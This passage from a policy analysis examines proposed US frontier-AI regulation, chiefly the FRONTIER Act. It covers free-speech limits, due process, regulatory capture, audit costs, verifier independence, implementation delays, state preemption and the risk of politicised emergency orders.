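The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech without a strong reason. Courts have not settled how it applies to AI. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms researchers write, but not a model's weights, which are the numbers a computer uses to run the model. It probably also protects text a person creates with a model's help, although the model itself has no speech rights.

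A government order that stopped a researcher from publishing an article about a new method of attack would directly restrict speech, and courts almost never allow such orders. Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A rule that made a company check users' identities before letting them generate working exploits looks more like regulating a dangerous tool, so it would be easier to defend.

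Even if courts treated access to a model as speech, the government could require approval under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film licensing board, the Supreme Court said that officials must decide quickly, a court must review any refusal promptly, and the censor must prove its case. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but 45 days without ordinary court review might be too long. The exception for constitutional claims may keep courts from striking that provision down. Earlier court review would make the law easier to defend in court and would help companies whose models were restricted by mistake.

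Users also have an interest in fair treatment. Under the constitutional right to due process, a person usually gets a hearing before the government takes away something they are legally entitled to. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly what an AI developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The same advice applies to users. If a law gave every applicant who met published criteria a right to access, officials would need a reason to withdraw it, and applicants would have definite grounds for appeal.

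### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks opposes licensing because he thinks it would serve the companies that ask for it. Axios reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He had told CBS News in September that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he put responsibility for safety on the developers. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

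Anthropic did not need permission to hold back Mythos, but its decision could not stop a competitor from selling a similar model to everyone. A law is mainly useful for restraining companies that do not want to be careful and for protecting careful companies from losing customers to them.

Sacks has a better point about costs. A $20m safety audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company earning $5bn a year, and 40% of the revenue of one earning $50m. If both had to pay, the larger company would gain from the rule even if the audit achieved nothing. Khan warns that audits could work like a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to build their first frontier model.

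The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by exempting smaller developers. Only companies that have earned more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI over three years would have to hire a verification organisation. However, a start-up with little revenue could build a dangerous model and avoid the closest supervision. A rule based on a model's measured abilities would cover that start-up, and the government could pay for the start-up's tests so that the cost doesn't favour large companies.

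Other critics of the industry distrust Amodei's motives but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

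Secret, informal rules, like the government's testing framework, are easier to capture than public ones. Normal rulemaking requires an agency to publish a draft, take comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Khan considers this process a safeguard against capture. It lets a small company see what Anthropic asked for and object before the rule takes effect, though it does not make the company as influential as Anthropic.

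AI companies could also gain undue influence over their testers. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government-run testing service might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. If a verification firm under the FRONTIER Act lost one of those laboratories as a client, it might lose a fifth of its possible market. Letting the Commerce Department assign verifiers and rotate them every few years would reduce the pressure to please the laboratories, even if the companies still paid for the testing.

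### Slow rules and political officials

The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules. Once the first suitable verifier received a licence, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, the first assessments might not begin until about 18 months after the bill passed. If open models took five months to match today's best models, anyone could by then have been downloading the equivalents for more than a year.

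The Secretary could issue emergency orders against a dangerous model immediately, without waiting for these rules. The bill also contains no delay for its ban on some state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish their new federal safety frameworks, so states could lose powers before the federal replacements were working. Congress could fix this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal equivalent took effect.

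*Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the state rules could also be lost for nothing if the federal law does not survive review. It criticises the sponsors for dropping whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company ignored a leak or chose a partner for political reasons. They are less likely to report it if they could lose their jobs.

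Access decisions could still be political under a statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would come from the Secretary of Commerce, whose department issued the June export order. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, but the Secretary appoints that person and can overrule their advice. An administration that wanted to punish a company could shut down its best model for up to 45 days before a court examined the evidence.

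The bill does make such an order riskier for the administration. The Secretary would have to give reasons, would have to share the evidence if the developer asked for a hearing, and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Congress could strengthen this protection by combining the FRONTIER Act's hearing with the AI Kill Switch Act's immediate access to a court. It could also let affected customers take part, since a small company that depends on a model may have more to lose in 45 days than the company that built it.
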